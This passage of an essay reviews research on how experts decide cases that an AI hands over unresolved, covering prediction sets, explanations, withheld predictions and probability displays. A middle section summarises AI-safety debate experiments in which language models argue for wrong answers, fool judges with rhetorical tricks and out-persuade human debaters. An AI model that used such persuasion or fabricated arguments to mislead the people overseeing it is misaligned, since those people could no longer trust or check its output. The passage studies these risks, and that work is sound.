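ContextBuddy could also cause trouble with dilemmas because it selects information that should lead to a correct decision with little remaining uncertainty. If the evidence conflicts, it could favour evidence that points the same way and leave out what made the case difficult. The expert would then see a clear case for one side and might not realise there had been a dilemma. For cases handed over because of a conflict, ContextBuddy would need to keep the strongest evidence on each side.

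### A short list without reasons

A prediction set is a much shorter display that lists options without giving arguments for them. Paat and Shen cite several studies, including one by Straitouri and colleagues, as showing that such sets can improve people's classifications. The improvement should depend on which options the set leaves out.

Paat and Shen use a simple model of this, in which a person keeps the same relative preferences among whatever options remain. Suppose a patient has disease A. Without help, a doctor would choose A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 10% of the time. The model predicts the following:

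| Options in the set | Chance that the doctor chooses A |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% |
| A and B | 60 / (60 + 30) = 67% |
| A and C | 60 / (60 + 10) = 86% |
| B and C | 0% |

The set helps most when it removes B, the disease the doctor is most likely to confuse with A. If the set includes the right answer for 90% of patients but always keeps the confusing alternative, the doctor's accuracy is 90% of 67%, or 60%, which is no better than without the set. If it always removes the confusing alternative, accuracy rises to 77%.

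This is a problem for dilemmas, because the options the program can't rule out may be the same ones that confuse the expert. With only two possible diagnoses, such as benign and malignant, a set that contains both doesn't narrow the choice. A set is more useful when there are many options and the program can eliminate most of them, even if it can't choose among the last two or three.

Paat and Shen assume this model in their simulation, because the people whose labels they used had never seen a prediction set. Real experts could behave differently. For instance, a doctor who had not thought of B might take it seriously because it was on the list.

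Adding reasons to the list might help where the list alone does not. An experiment from the 1990s separated the two. Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, recruited 42 general practitioners in Oxfordshire, who prescribed drugs for 36 simulated patients based on real consultations. The doctors worked with three levels of support:

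1. An alphabetical list of drugs.
2. A list of preferred drugs.
3. The same list of preferred drugs, with explanations available for the suggestions.

Comparing levels 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the shorter list, and comparing levels 2 and 3 isolates the effect of the reasons. Le and colleagues' experiment does not allow the second comparison because no group saw a list of options without evidence.

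CAPSULE varied the display of reasons, but only to a limited extent. The explanations supported the computer's suggestions rather than giving a balanced case for and against each drug. One of the main measures was how often doctors overlooked a cheaper drug that worked equally well. The computer can already identify the better choice in such cases, so even a clear benefit from the explanations would be weak evidence that they help doctors choose between options the computer cannot rank.

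### What it costs to make people think

Reading evidence took Le and colleagues' participants no extra time, but asking people to work through their own reasoning can slow them down. Reicherts and colleagues tested this with 21 people who managed an imaginary investment portfolio. Eighteen had experience with exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of assets and trade like a single share. The other three understood investing but had never bought such funds. Participants could choose from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio.

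In one round, a language model recommended which funds to buy or sell. In the other, participants wrote down their plan and reasons, and the model commented on the text. It pointed out gaps in the reasoning, such as a lack of diversification, but was instructed not to recommend particular funds. The researchers randomised the order of the two rounds.

The second design resembles Prudence, but it does not provide evidence for every option, because the comments build on the participant's own plan.

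| | Recommendation | Comments on the participant's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 13 | 20 |
| Mental effort score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Increase in countries represented | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes on average, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. At that rate, an expert would need about 28 hours to write out their reasoning for 200 dilemmas. Writing only a few words about the deciding reason would take much less time, but it might also make the expert think less.

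The benefits are uncertain. Participants varied so much that the difference in countries could easily be due to chance, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests. When participants received a recommendation, twice as many felt confident before seeing the results as felt satisfied afterwards. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied on the recommendations too much. Alternatively, they may have felt less responsible for the decisions and blamed the software when the results were bad.

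Comments on a person's own plan have a different weakness, which is that people can read them selectively. One participant admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Others who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to stick to it and got little from the comments, while those who were still deciding found them more useful. This fits the earlier worry about an expert who leans towards green and reads only the arguments for green. It also suggests that experts should see the arguments before they settle on an answer.

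The participants were experienced, but the best portfolio depends on how much risk the investor will accept, so their task was closer to the household's decision about whether to buy than to a diagnosis with a hidden right answer. Eleven participants preferred recommendations and ten preferred comments, so a single design would probably disappoint many users.

According to Reicherts and colleagues' summary, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared giving pilots recommendations with giving them continuous support, which gathered relevant information and highlighted constraints at nearby airports without naming one as the best. Pilots accepted the continuous support more readily and were less likely to over-rely on it. They decided faster when they had both. The choice is somewhat like a dilemma because several airports might be acceptable. But the machine could recommend one, so it had not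 reached the point where it would need to hand the case over.

### Clinicians who are unsure

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022), health professionals reported that explanations helped with difficult cases. The researchers asked 23 professionals, from nurses to consultants, whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. The professionals had help from CORONET, a program that scores the severity of a patient's illness from 0 to 3 and recommends admission if the score is above 1.

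For the first five patients, participants saw the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw how the patient compared with earlier patients, and a chart of the facts that moved the score towards admission or discharge. With only two options, the chart in effect gave evidence for both, but participants still saw the recommendation.

In each group of five, the researchers included a patient whom the program would wrongly send home. One such patient had kidney problems three days after chemotherapy. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so the clinician had to notice this emergency.

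Wysocki and colleagues report mixed results. Explanations helped clinicians when they were unsure what to do, and made them less likely to follow the program automatically. Less experienced staff also learned from the explanations. But a significant group of participants relied on the program more, used the explanations to confirm what they already believed, or found them laborious. The explanations also did little to help people understand the program's limitations.

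The design makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the explanations. Everyone saw the same patients in the same order, and the explanations always came second. Practice, tiredness or differences between the patients could have produced some of the change.

"Unsure" also refers to the clinicians, not the program. A doctor can find a case difficult even when the program reaches a definite conclusion, or can easily resolve the program's dilemma by knowing one more fact. The study therefore supports giving explanations to hesitant doctors, but it did not test whether explanations help when the program has no answer.

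Other studies of clinicians mostly record their preferences, and many clinicians like the idea of seeing several options. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians particularly valued a display that compared the outcomes of several possible treatment decisions. AI support with explanations also made cases seem harder to them. The researchers think the evidence may have led clinicians to consider more factors, especially when it went against their own judgment. If so, some extra difficulty may mean the display is working, although it would still make the job more tiring.

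Clinicians also seem to want more explanation for the kinds of cases a program would hand over. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* contrasted choosing a bed for a patient, which needs little explanation, with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Doctors in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) objected to a system that gave the same types of argument for every case, however clear or ambiguous it was. Some wanted more information, while others worried about having too much to read. Sending full arguments only with dilemmas would partly address both concerns.

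A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said they might click for an explanation if they disagreed with the AI's prediction, but probably not if it matched their own impression. An unresolved dilemma comes with no prediction to disagree with, so clinicians with this habit might never open the arguments. The display should therefore show at least the main reasons for each option from the start.

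Liking explanations is also different from deciding well with them. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), only 2.3% of participants preferred AI support without explanations. The explanations improved their referrals, but people working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations could help a person and a machine do better together than either could alone. Le and colleagues cite it among the studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This undermines the team, because one of the main things a person can contribute is catching the machine's mistakes.

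In both of those studies, the machine recommends an answer. With a dilemma, it gives no recommendation that experts could accept too readily, and the team only has to beat the machine's best guess, which is less accurate than its usual answers. In the example where the guess is right 70% of the time, an expert who gets 75% of the dilemmas right improves the team, even if the machine is far more than 75% accurate on ordinary cases.

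### From ordinary cases to dilemmas

The favourable results from ordinary cases may not carry over to dilemmas. In the house-price experiment, the weights usually favoured one price, so participants who followed them would often have reached the model's answer and been correct when the model was. In a dilemma with two options, the displayed arguments give no good reason to choose either side, so someone who relies only on them may do no better than chance.

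Any further accuracy has to come from what the expert knows that isn't on the display. Members of the public rarely have such knowledge, so studies of them could underestimate how much experts would gain from seeing both sides.

The error could also go the other way, because an expert who already has the deciding fact would have more to read and gain nothing from the display. The evidence on experience is also complicated. Wysocki and colleagues found that less experienced staff benefited in particular, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports research on skin disease in which both the benefits and the risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise.

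Showing experts the arguments for each option is most likely to help when the arguments remind them to use relevant knowledge they already have. The stroke program's arguments might do this for a vascular specialist, but the endometrial program's arguments probably would not do it for a gynaecologist, who could spend several minutes reading both sides without finding the decision any easier.

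## Do opposing arguments help when a language model writes them?

In the bean program, an option gets an argument only if some rule supports it. A large smooth bean produces an argument for white and none for black or green, so the expert learns something from the existence of an argument. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for an option without any such rule. If asked to argue that the large smooth bean is black, one might write that black beans have already come out of this bag, and that a large bean is only a small one that had more room to grow. The argument would read well, but no rule or observation would support it.

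A developer who asks a language model to argue for each option will therefore get two arguments even when there is no dilemma, so the expert can't tell a real conflict from one the model produced on request. The arguments also may not reflect how any program arrived at the options, a problem that Gorgias largely avoids. But a language model can draw on material the endometrial program never had, such as a patient's notes, and it works where nobody has written rules.

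Researchers in AI safety have studied a similar arrangement since 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. Two models argue for different answers and attack each other's claims, then a human judge chooses an answer. Irving and his colleagues assumed that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

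Researchers usually compare opposing arguments with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. They assign that answer at random, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. Random assignment makes this a harsh test of one-sided advice, because an ordinary assistant argues for the answer it rates most likely. The test is more realistic for dilemmas, since a program that can't rank two options might do little better than chance if it had to recommend one.

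### Early experiments with human debaters

In the first studies, people wrote the arguments as stand-ins for future models. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science fiction stories. Each argument came with one to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words.

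The workers were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the extracts raised this to 72–74%. Adding the arguments as well gave 68–72%, no better than with the extracts alone. Workers also chose an option about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument.

Those arguments did not respond to each other, which might explain why they did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also selected 16 of the better judges and gave them up to five minutes per decision. Judges who saw arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and extracts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges could also decline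 to answer, and when the researchers made declining more attractive, judges gave fewer wrong answers, but the arguments still made no difference.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the task so that the judge couldn't open the story at all. The debaters, mostly members of a university debating team, could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them and chose when to stop. This time debate helped, with judges right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions.

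Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as both debater and consultant and found no clear difference. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also kept repeating itself, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had appeared before. The researchers added the consultancies and the GPT-4 sessions months after the human debates began, so the comparisons are not fully controlled.

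### Stronger models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result from a later model in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a model rated most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story. Both formats had a 900-word limit, so any advantage for debate could not come from giving the judge more to read. The 21 human judges, who again had no access to the story, answered 47 questions.

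| Who argued | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy.

This study showed that models could argue well enough for debate to beat one-sided advice. It also gave some support to the assumption that truth has an advantage in debate. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, a model acting as judge became more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Human judges also did worse with weaker debaters.

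But one finding from 2022 may still hold. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues showed people the quotations without the arguments. Khan and colleagues did test this with a model as judge. The model was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Much of the improvement from 60% to 88% could therefore come from the quotations. Of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

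This suggests that the display for an expert with a dilemma should put extracts from the patient's record first and keep the model's own prose short. Accuracy also depends on who decides. When Khan and colleagues left out judgments made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining several judges' answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, raised it to between 95% and 98%. A clinic could similarly send a dilemma to a second expert when the first remains unsure.

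### Claims about the real world

Unlike judges of an unfamiliar story, people who check facts about the world often start with an opinion and can look things up. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 online workers checked claims with a language model's explanations or with a search engine. Those who read the explanations worked faster than those who searched and were about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong.

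Explanations of why the claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, but they did not make people significantly more accurate than a search engine did. Adding the model's explanations to search results was also no better than giving people search results alone. This fits the earlier findings about extracts, because a search engine leads people to passages they can read for themselves.

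Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with strong prior views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The judges were asked whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Each judge answered, questioned either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposing ones over three rounds, and then answered again.

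Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% when they heard both sides and fell from 61% to 60% when they heard only one. Mainstream judges benefited most from the second adviser. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with two advisers and fell from 63% to 56% with one. Sceptical judges improved with either format, and the difference between formats was too small to distinguish from chance.

The study is also relevant to the expert who already leans towards green. Hearing both sides did more to protect confident judges from bad advice than to change their minds when they were wrong. Among judges who began with at least 70% confidence in a correct answer, 13% abandoned it after hearing both sides, compared with 27% after hearing one. Judges who were just as confident in a wrong answer corrected it only a third of the time after hearing both sides.

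Rahman and colleagues also report how judges did when the single adviser was right and when it was wrong. Combining their figures gives the following:

| What the judge heard | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|
| One side, arguing for the right answer | 84% |
| One side, arguing for the wrong answer | 37% |
| Both sides | 70% |

Suppose the single adviser were right 70% of the time instead of half the time. If judges responded to its advice in the same way, they would be right about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%), which is no worse than hearing both sides. Someone who always followed the adviser would do equally well. On these figures, hearing both sides is better than one-sided advice only when the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. The program's best guess in the earlier clash of arguments was roughly that accurate.

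### Persuasion as a risk to the judge

A debate can go wrong if one side wins through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each judge one debate about a detective story. Two models accused different suspects, and only one accusation was true. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding its case, using jargon, arguing with fallacies or returning to points the judge had seen early on.

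The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which tricks worked. The average effect is probably larger than for rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six model judges and turned none of them against the side using it.

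Noticing the trick may help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Neither comparison proves that a warning or a checklist would work, because more careful readers might be better at both noticing tricks and judging.

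Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Order may not explain the gap, because the study used only four stories and the truthful side spoke first in the same two throughout. Those two stories may have been easier. Overall, judges did little better than chance, though Liu and colleagues had made the task hard by pairing each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. The study had no group that heard only one side or no debate, so it isn't clear whether the debates helped at all.

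*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models can change people's opinions when nobody argues the other side. Participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Models shifted the ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. After being coached against the model that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

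The gap disappeared when the researchers made the model write at human length and speed. Without that limit, its replies in the first study averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The model's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments with a similar result, in which how much factual information a message contained mattered more than tailoring it to the person or using a larger model.

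Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between two persuaders or to find a correct answer, so any lesson for experts is an inference. Two equally persuasive cases might largely cancel each other out. The greater danger is that the cases are uneven. If the model finds eight facts for one diagnosis and three for the other, an expert could choose the diagnosis with the longer list even if the three facts are stronger. A maximum length for each side would limit this.

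Expertise may make people harder for a model to persuade, but probably not by much. The models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The participants were members of the public, though, and specialists reading about their own field might be harder to sway.

### When should an expert benefit?

Three differences between the experiments seem to matter most for dilemmas: whether the judge can check the evidence, how much less the judge knows than the debaters, and whether the question has one correct answer.

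Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. Liu and colleagues told their models to stick to the facts, but their judges had no source text to check, which may be one reason those judges did so much worse. A hospital could have software confirm that each quotation appears in the patient's notes.

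This would catch invented quotations but not selective ones. An opponent can sometimes supply what the other side left out, but can also miss it. In 67% of the cases where Khan and colleagues' judges chose wrongly after a debate, the side with the right answer had used poor evidence. An expert should therefore be able to search the notes as well as read the extracts.

The knowledge gap may explain why debate failed in 2022 and worked later. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the story themselves, so the arguments had less to add. The later judges knew only what the debaters told them about the story. A doctor who has examined the patient is more like the 2022 judges and may gain little from a model's summary, but could be more like the later judges if the deciding fact is in a thousand pages of notes that only the model has read. Michael and colleagues warn that they tested only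 a gap in access to information. Debate might work differently if the model also reasons better than the judge.

Finally, the reading studies used questions that everyone who had time to read the story answered the same way. The debater with that answer could usually find something in the text to support it. Even so, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated about one answer in ten as completely arguable. A dilemma about a diagnosis also has a correct answer, but the available evidence may not favour it. Two models would then each produce a persuasive case from notes that can't settle the question, and the more fluent case might win.

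A rule-based program could reduce this risk by deciding which options deserve an argument, with the language model used only to explain the rules and find relevant extracts. Options with no support would then get no argument. None of these studies tested this combination.

The household's decision about whether to buy has no correct answer that the better argument could reveal. Michael and colleagues point out that models would need to learn about the judge's goals and situation before arguing such questions. They also warn that a debater could persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that leads to a choice against the judge's own interests.

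## Should the expert be told which way the machine leaned?

A program in a dilemma cannot rank its arguments, but its records may still favour one answer. Of 20 past cases with the clash of arguments described earlier, 14 turned out benign. The program could show the expert that figure or leave it out. It could also present the case without mentioning that it had failed to reach a conclusion.

The program's record can change the right answer. Suppose a gynaecologist finds something that doubles the odds of cancer. If she started from even odds, the chance of cancer is now 67%. If she started from the program's record of 6 malignant cases to 14 benign, the odds become 12 to 14 and the chance is 46%.

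As with the fever and aches earlier, this counts evidence twice if her finding reflects the same irregular texture the program measured. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and analyse when it makes people decide worse with a machine's advice than without it. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz found that radiologists made the same mistake and also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own (working paper, abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, the best system gives cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

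### Animals in the long grass

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what people should be told when a model hands them a case. Selective prediction means that a system answers only the cases it is fit to answer. They used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. A model sorted the photographs into "animal" and "no animal", and handed over the roughly 1% whose scores fell in an uncertain range.

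The researchers recruited 198 members of the public and showed each of them 80 photographs that the model had handed over, 20 with each of four messages. They chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half.

| What came with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
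| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report for pairs of conditions. Participants did best when they were told about the hand-over but not the prediction. On average, telling them about the hand-over raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, and telling them the prediction lowered it by 2.4 points.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder because it implied a difficult photograph, but they did not record how long people took. The notice gave participants new information because they hadn't been told that every photograph was a handed-over one. An expert who receives only dilemmas would learn nothing from it. Hiding a hand-over is possible only where experts also see ordinary cases, and this experiment gives little reason to do it. An experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, summarised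 in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), suggests that the notice is not essential either, because handing over cases improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it.

Showing people the prediction did harm because a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points compared with the photograph alone, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. Without help, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so there were more answers for a wrong prediction to change. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure, as experts often will be with a dilemma.

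On these figures, showing the prediction raises accuracy once the model is right more than about 63% of the time. The model was right on about 58% of all the photographs it would have handed over, so showing its prediction would still have lowered accuracy slightly. A prediction that is right 70% of the time would raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

Telling people that the model could not decide also seems to protect them from a wrong prediction. When participants saw the prediction without this notice, they were right in only 42% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with an average of 51% across the other three conditions, including the one with both messages. A system that shows its leaning should therefore at least include this notice.

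Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. The notice helped both of them, but the prediction and the notice had a somewhat different combined effect on them than on the public. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every data set or level of expertise.

### A blank where a diagnosis should be

Withholding a prediction has its own drawback when the rest of the display stays in place. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine written cases, all based on real patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition), or none of them. Each disease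 has its own treatment.

Clinicians handled the first three patients alone. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either an AI's score for every disease or only some of those scores. In place of each missing score, the screen showed "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
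|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level. But clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

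They offer two possible causes. Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean that. Or the diseases that still had scores may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely. The rise in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the clinicians who had used such software were also older and more often physicians.

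The study has other limits. No group had predictions removed without the message, so the effect could come from the message, the missing predictions, or both. Participants always did the unaided assessments first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and the ones they chose were right only 10% of the time, so showing them was bound to do more harm than showing a leaning that is right 70% of the time.

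Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, 2026) found in simulations that withholding unreliable predictions improves accuracy when the AI is better than the clinicians. They simulated the clinicians too, so their study could not have detected how real clinicians react to the withholding itself.

A program that works with arguments can word its notice more clearly. The notice could give a reason to treat for pneumonia and a reason not to, and state that the program can't rank them. A doctor is less likely to read "no pneumonia" into this notice than into a blank beside two scores, though nobody has tested this wording.

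### The case for showing the leaning

The best evidence for openness comes from a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could look things up. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had followed it.

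The researchers therefore recommend letting the machine decide when it is confident and giving people the remaining statements along with its estimate of the probability that each is true. Their reasoning depends on how people's accuracy changes with the estimate they see. Suppose people are right 66% of the time when the estimate is 35% or 65%, and 62% of the time when it is 50%. With equal numbers of statements at 35% and 65%, people who see the estimates are right 66% of the time. If they know only that half the statements are true, they judge each one as if its estimate were 50%, and are right 62% of the time. Showing the estimate helps whenever the curve relating accuracy to the estimate is convex, meaning that it bends upwards as in this example.

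The real curve was nearly flat over the range that people would handle, so showing them the estimate would help little. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the team would get 75.1% of all statements right if people saw the estimate on the statements handed to them, and 74.8% if they didn't. The difference on the handed-over statements alone would be somewhat larger than 0.3 points, but still small. In a second experiment with new participants, there was no statistically significant difference between the two designs.

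The estimate was far more useful when people had to decide every case, because they then also saw the machine's confident estimates. Predicted accuracy was 73.5% with the estimate and 67.3% without it. A "stoplight" version with only three possible estimates did almost as well, at 73.2%. This result is weak evidence about dilemmas, where the machine has no confident estimate.

The fact-checkers seem to have handled a weak leaning better than the people looking for animals, perhaps partly because the fact-checkers saw a probability. Bondi and colleagues' participants read that the model "predicts no animal present", with no indication of how unsure it was. The fact-checkers also gave the AI's estimate about the right weight, and their main error was trusting their own judgment too much.

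A leaning that looks like a firm answer can badly mislead an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct classifications fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest.

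Advice can also lead people to answer when they should hold back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and when people had an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment with 863 participants, advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 11 when something was. For an expert with a dilemma, saying "I don't know" may lead to a good decision, such as ordering the thyroid test that would distinguish between two diagnoses.

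A program that reveals its leaning should give the expert the count behind it, such as "Of 20 past cases with these arguments, 14 were benign," so the expert can see how weak the evidence is and how few cases support it. If the program displays only "Leans benign," a doctor can't see either and could take it as advice to send the patient home.

### Learning when to show it

The experiments disagree about whether a leaning helps, and the answer may differ from case to case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose that a system learn when to give a person extra information, such as a model's prediction. Unlike learning to defer, which sometimes lets the machine decide, their method leaves every decision to the person. For a case x, the value of the information is

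VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the person's chance of error without the information and r₁ is the chance of error with it. (The method also works with other measures of loss.) The best policy follows the earlier rule for spending a limited number of questions: show the information where this value is highest, and never where it is negative. Here is an invented example with three equal groups of dilemmas:

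| Group | Chance of error, leaning hidden | Chance of error, leaning shown | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

If the system may show its leaning in only a third of cases, it should show it in group A. If there is no limit, it should show it in groups A and B but still hide it in group C.

One person can't judge the same case afresh with and without the information. The researchers therefore use decisions by different people on the same cases, some with the information and some without, and train models to predict the errors under each condition. On possibly fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without a model's prediction and 76% with it. Showing the prediction only where it was likely to help raised accuracy to about 81%. On blurred images, accuracy was about 77% without a prediction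 set, 85% with one and 86% with the best selection.

A simpler rule showed people the prediction on the emails where the model was least certain, and their decisions got steadily worse as it showed more predictions. Uncertainty measures how hard a case is, but the prediction doesn't necessarily help with hard cases. Since every dilemma is uncertain, a program can't use uncertainty alone to decide when to reveal its leaning.

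Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with a total of 545 people to compare the learned policy with letting people request the information themselves. The policy led to better decisions on the images (80% correct, against 77%), but there was no reliable difference on the emails. People followed the advice on emails less often when they hadn't asked for it (85% of the time) than when they had (96%). An expert might also take the machine's leaning more seriously after asking to see it, which helps only if the leaning is right.

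The method can only show or hide a block of information as a whole. A developer could adapt it to dilemmas by always showing the arguments and using the method to choose whether to add the machine's leaning. Collecting enough data would be harder. If experts get about 65% of dilemmas right, measuring the difference between two displays to within five percentage points takes roughly 700 decisions with each display. A clinic would need that many for every group of dilemmas it wanted to treat separately.

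The method also depends on people responding only to what is on the screen for the current case. Experts who see the machine's leaning on some dilemmas but not others may start to wonder what its absence means, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study perhaps did.

### When the arguments give it away

Hiding the machine's leaning is harder when the expert also sees arguments. If one diagnosis has a strong argument and its rival a weak one, the expert will notice, and making the two arguments look equally strong would distort the evidence.

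The expert may also see a leaning that the records don't support. In the group of 14 endometrial dilemmas, for example, the longer arguments for "malignant" could sway an expert even if most of the images were benign. Showing the count would correct this, which is a good reason not to hide it permanently.

The program could reasonably show the arguments at their natural strength from the start and withhold the count until the expert has made a judgment. A doctor can check an argument against the patient. If an argument for flu relies on a fever, for example, the doctor can take the patient's temperature. The count gives the doctor nothing to examine, and it is hard to tell how much of it overlaps with what the doctor already knows.

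### Asking for a first judgment

If the expert answers before seeing anything from the program, the program can't influence that answer. This should reduce anchoring, and a doctor who already has the deciding fact can skip the arguments. But people may defend an answer once they have given it. In the investment experiment described earlier, participants with a detailed plan tended to stick to it. A quick answer with a confidence rating would probably commit the expert less than a written justification.

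For most dilemmas, a better order might be:

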